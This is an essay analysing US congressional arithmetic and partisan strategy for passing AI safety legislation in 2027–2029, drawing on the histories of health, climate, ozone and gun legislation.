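| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259–262 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A filibuster lets a minority of senators prevent a final vote on a bill. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, ending a filibuster would take the votes of 9% of Republican senators. Overriding a veto would take 25% of Republican senators and 16 to 18% of House Republicans. If five Democratic senators opposed the bill, its supporters would need 9 Republican senators to end a filibuster and 16 to override a veto.

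Overriding a Trump veto would therefore take another seven senators and about 30 representatives. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto threat as a chance to get lighter rules, a result that advocates of strict rules have reason to fear. But by December, Trump's own officials were asking AI companies to hire outside auditors, so he might not veto every AI bill.

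The congressional scholar Sarah Binder told Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, that a bill written to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are near the center. Twelve would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, though the override could still fail in the House. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute said that such coalitions no longer looked inconceivable, particularly on bills that take power back from the president. Most of the serious AI bills would do the opposite by giving new powers to the Commerce Department.

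Democrats could also abolish the filibuster. They would need 51 votes because Vice President Vance would break a tie in the Republicans' favor, but they could still succeed if five members of their caucus voted no. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) names four members who have publicly opposed abolishing it: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. Even if the rest of the caucus voted to abolish it, Trump could veto the resulting bills until January 2029.

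A Democratic president in 2029 would change the calculation. The table assumes that Democrats keep the same number of seats, which is far from certain because the whole House and a third of the Senate are up for election in 2028.

| Situation | House Republicans needed | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28, Trump vetoes the bill | 28–31 | 11 |
| 2027–28, Trump signs the bill | 0 | 4 |
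| 2029, Democratic president, filibuster kept | 0 | 4 |
| 2029, Democratic president, filibuster abolished | 0 | 0 |

Without the filibuster, Democrats could lose six Senate seats and still pass a bill with their own vice president's tie-breaking vote. They would need another Republican vote for each lost seat if they kept the filibuster.

### How long would a one-party law last?

The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, passed the Senate 60–39 in December 2009 without a Republican vote. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, but their attempt to repeal much of the law, under which millions of people would have lost their insurance, failed by one vote in the Senate. Other parts of the Democrats' health policy were easier to undo. Republicans later cut Medicaid and let some of the law's tax credits expire, which Democrats plan to reverse in 2027, according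 to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

The Democrats' 2022 climate law also passed without any Republican votes, and it did worse. In 2025 Republicans ended many of its clean-energy tax credits early, even though much of the investment was in Republican districts.

An AI safety law would probably resemble the climate law more than the health law. Its main benefit would be disasters that don't happen, so few voters would notice if it were repealed. If Democrats had abolished the filibuster to pass it, a later Republican majority could repeal it with 51 votes. A hostile president might not need a repeal, because he could appoint a regulator who approved every model. That could happen to a bipartisan law too, but its Republican sponsors would have some reason to object.

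An ambitious one-party plan may also fail to pass. Stevenson recalls that Bill Clinton's health care plan never reached a final vote even though Democrats controlled Congress. A smaller bipartisan health insurance law passed later.

### Staying out of party politics

One argument for strict nonpartisanship is that if AI safety became one party's cause and the other party came to oppose it completely, rules could disappear after any election. A few years without them might be long enough for a catastrophe. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups can control an issue for years, changing policy only in small steps, but that policy can change suddenly once the issue becomes a public fight.

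How bad polarization would be depends on how many rules AI safety requires. Even a party that opposes a cause usually accepts some of its measures. For example, many Republicans who dislike gun control still want to keep guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Someone who thinks a few basic tests would prevent disaster can worry less about polarization than someone who thinks safety requires a long list of strict rules.

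To keep the issue from becoming identified with either party, advocates would present AI risk as a technical problem and appeal to values that nearly everyone shares, such as concern for future generations. They would neither join nor attack the movement against biased algorithms, which many people associate with the left. They would brief journalists of different political leanings and ask experts from both parties to sign joint statements. AI companies would report incidents to a confidential database, much as pilots report near misses.

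Protecting the ozone layer stayed a bipartisan issue long enough to produce a treaty. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83–0. Republican support wasn't inevitable, since Reagan's interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. But scientists had measured the damage, only a few companies made the chemicals, and the largest of them, DuPont, had come to support international limits and was working on substitutes.

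Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, some of which favor regulation. But nobody can measure the risk of losing control over AI as directly as scientists measured the ozone hole, and AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell.

Gun control became partisan partly because of what its opponents did. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members threw out leaders who had focused on hunting, conservation and marksmanship. The new leaders focused on the right to own guns, and in 1980 the association endorsed Reagan for president. More neutral language from gun control advocates probably wouldn't have prevented this. Trump and the tech right can similarly make AI partisan whatever AI safety advocates do.

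Gun control also shows that Congress can pass a modest bipartisan law on a partisan issue. In 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators voted for a gun law that needed only ten Republican votes. That fits Binder's point about how quickly a compromise can gain votes.

American charities can't legally campaign for or against candidates, so many groups have to be nonpartisan. The Horizon Institute, for example, places fellows with both parties. But neutrality has drawbacks. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an essay written for effective altruists, argues that people who avoid discussing politicians in public end up understanding politics badly. Its example is the Trump administration's 2025 spending cuts, which surprised most people in the movement although they may have been the decade's biggest event in global health. People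 who avoid campaigns also lose a common route into jobs in the next administration.

Advocates who act neutrally may still not be seen as neutral. Leicht points out in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians ask their aides about the safety advocates they meet, and that the answers often make it hard for those advocates to pass as neutral advisers. Most established groups probably have this problem, given the attacks on their donors and former colleagues.

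Some advocates favor the more practical rule of endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. This would have kept advocates from relying only on Biden's executive order. However, only one of the three major AI proposals of December 2026 had a Republican sponsor, so the rule would let the less interested party decide what advocates may support.

### Allying with the Democrats

The main argument for allying with a party is that partisan effort has produced much major policy. A party brings voters, donors and experienced staff. It can pass major laws when it has a majority, and it can still win smaller decisions in government agencies when it doesn't. Environmentalists and people on both sides of the abortion debate have kept working through parties despite many defeats, with help from private donors. A proposal that offends nobody is also easy to ignore, and Congress passed none of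 the bipartisan AI oversight bills of 2023 and 2024.

Few AI safety groups openly side with a party. The populist groups Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together came fairly close in 2026, because nearly all their general-election targets were Republicans. Blue Rose Research, which tests messages about AI, works with Democrats.

It isn't clear how much lasting harm an alliance with Democrats would do. In a discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one commenter argued that technical work with the Biden administration had been enough to create lasting Republican opposition. Another doubted that the opposition would last, because Republicans in Congress had since shown interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. The Trump administration's later requests for early access to models suggest that the second commenter was closer to right. But Biden's officials had worked on AI fairly quietly,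 and an open alliance during a presidential campaign might do more damage.

### Does a party's support taint a popular issue?

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that advocates worry too much about polarization. He says that taking up a popular issue makes a partisan politician look better without making the issue look worse. He limits this claim to issues as popular and prominent as AI safety, or at least the aggressive regulation of AI companies, had become by November 2026.

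In two of Lovely's examples, Trump retreated under intense partisan criticism, once over tariffs and once over the federal immigration operation in Minneapolis. In another, Republican attacks on Joe Biden's border policy didn't make Democrats want a looser border. In the last, Bernie Sanders criticized Flock cameras, which record license plates, and many right-wing social media users agreed with him while insulting him.

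These examples support the claim that partisan criticism can hurt a politician who holds an unpopular position, but they don't show that the two parties' voters avoided polarizing. Immigration was one of the most partisan issues in the country throughout. Financial markets were falling when Trump paused many of his tariffs in April 2025, so Democratic criticism may not have been the main reason for the pause. The people who chose to reply to Sanders are a poor sample of Republicans.

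Climate change is a better test because the data cover almost three decades. Between 1998 and 2026, as Democratic leaders embraced the cause, belief that global warming had begun rose 36 points among Democratic voters and fell 19 points among Republican voters.

Lovely is right that partisan support did not make the belief less common overall. The average of the two parties rose from about 47% to 55%, and partisan support may have contributed to the increase. But the belief became less common among the voters whom Republican senators have to please. Overall popularity may be enough to hurt an unpopular president or win a national election, but a bill that needs 4 or 11 Republican senators also needs some support among Republicans.

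Lovely could answer that climate change was much less prominent when opinion on it divided than AI is now. Data centers provide some support for this, since Republican voters grew more opposed to them in 2026 while many Democrats in Congress were already criticizing AI. Any Republican reaction against Democratic hostility was evidently too weak to offset what those voters disliked about data centers. It might have more effect on their views about loss of control over AI, which they can't observe locally as they can data centers.

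Lovely's strongest point is about Trump, who may be the only person able to bring about a freeze on frontier AI development by himself. Lovely thinks persuading him will require making AI a much more prominent issue, with help from people who have large audiences, and many of those people are partisan. In the first big test, Trump called the warnings of September 2026 a hoax. But his administration then increased oversight that autumn, so the pressure may have had some effect.

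Lovely doesn't want advocates to rely on Democrats alone. He favors funding right-wing groups that focus on AI risk as well.

### Speaking to each party separately

*Politics is an EA blindspot* distinguishes nonpartisanship (avoiding party politics) from bipartisanship (having open partisans on both sides). It predicts that politicians will listen more readily to people who share their other goals. A conservative who has spent years working on family policy can tell a Republican senator that AI needs safety tests without seeming to speak for Democrats.

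The essay cites the cryptocurrency industry as a model, with some reason. The industry's political network, Fairshake, spent money on candidates in both parties, and a 2025 law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value) passed the Senate 68–30 with 18 Democratic votes. But few voters care much about stablecoins, so those Democrats took little political risk.

AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, is another of the essay's models, but a less encouraging one. It has long had allies in both parties, but by 2025 Gallup found that far more Democrats sympathized with the Palestinians than with the Israelis, while Republicans heavily favored the Israelis. A bipartisan organization can apparently keep its allies in Congress for some time after their voters have divided by party, but it can't necessarily prevent that division.

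In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht makes the best case for applying this approach to AI. He expected employees of frontier AI companies to become very rich as those companies went public, and many of them to spend the money on AI safety. If all that money went through a few organizations, opponents could easily identify and attack them. A heterodox Republican might also refuse to deal with a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist might refuse to deal with anyone close to an AI company. With more separate groups, each politician would be more likely to find one to trust.

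Leicht mainly criticizes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which ran advertisements against Democratic Representative Lori Trahan after she and a Republican colleague proposed the Great American AI Act. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, complains that the campaign ignored the draft's safety benefits and linked its limits on state laws to murders and school shootings. He understands why ARI did it. The group belonged to a very broad coalition against preemption, and most of that coalition would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI.

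Leicht also takes seriously the argument for concentrating resources, which is that Democrats will lead any regulation of technology and can't win without labor unions and child safety groups, so AI safety advocates should join that coalition or spend their money on something else. He replies that money does the most good when it helps a politician find a suitable message on AI, and much less when it buys more advertisements in a bitter race. The $23 million fight over Alex Bores supports this point. A drawback of his own plan is that a dozen groups might back incompatible bills and let Congress choose the weakest. He accepts some conflict because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best.

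Parts of this structure already exist. The Institute for Family Studies makes a conservative case for AI rules, and Public First backs candidates in both parties. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* similarly recommended that individual researchers look for proposals that serve both AI safety and American national interests. The Alliance for Secure AI speaks to both parties as one organization. After the midterms, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, urged Democrats to keep their promises on AI safety and asked both parties to "reach across the aisle", Giella reported.

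Tailoring the message to each audience risks looking insincere. *Politics is an EA blindspot* warns that people notice inauthenticity and care about it. Giving different reasons for the same rule isn't necessarily dishonest, because a safety test can protect both workers and national security. It is harder to defend Public First's praising Trump to some audiences and criticizing him to others, or a safety group's running an advertisement that never mentions safety. Each audience will eventually find out what the other was told, especially if opponents have money to publicize it.

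Groups can reduce the risk by hiring people who hold the views they express and by publishing the same list of policies everywhere. They also have to be open about their funders. Lovely notes that companies routinely give to both parties and that few groups refuse their money for that reason. He says famous partisan donors, such as George Soros on the left and Charles Koch on the right, may be an exception. Dustin Moskovitz, who gives only to Democrats, could become such a donor, and a conservative group would then find it awkward to accept his money.

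### Which strategy suits which situation?

Strict nonpartisanship is better for organizations whose work is useless unless both parties trust it, such as those that test AI models or write technical standards. It also suits narrow measures, such as incident reporting, that Congress might pass with little public attention. But it is a poor way to stop a president or a well-funded industry from opposing a bill.

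An alliance with Democrats makes the most sense if the necessary rules are too strict for almost any Republican and can wait until 2029. Several things would then have to go right. Suppose, as an invented example, that Democrats have a 50% chance of winning the presidency, a 60% chance of also holding Congress if they do, and a 40% chance of abolishing the filibuster after that:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

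They would have a 12% chance of being able to pass a strict law without Republicans, assuming they could agree on its contents. A compromise with a 20% chance of passing in 2027 would be the better bet if it were at least 60% as valuable as the strict law (0.12 ÷ 0.20). Someone who thinks a weak law is nearly worthless would prefer to hold out for the strict one, unless they expect the danger to arrive before 2029.

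Separate organizations for each party are the better choice if the important decisions come before 2029, because any law passed before then needs either Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes. They also hedge against a Republican victory in 2028, after which advocates allied only with Democrats might have to wait until 2033 for a friendly president. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* recommends finding and nominating a good candidate, and advocates with allies in both parties could try to do that in both primaries. But this strategy requires credible conservatives who believe in the cause, and advocates can't quickly create them with money.
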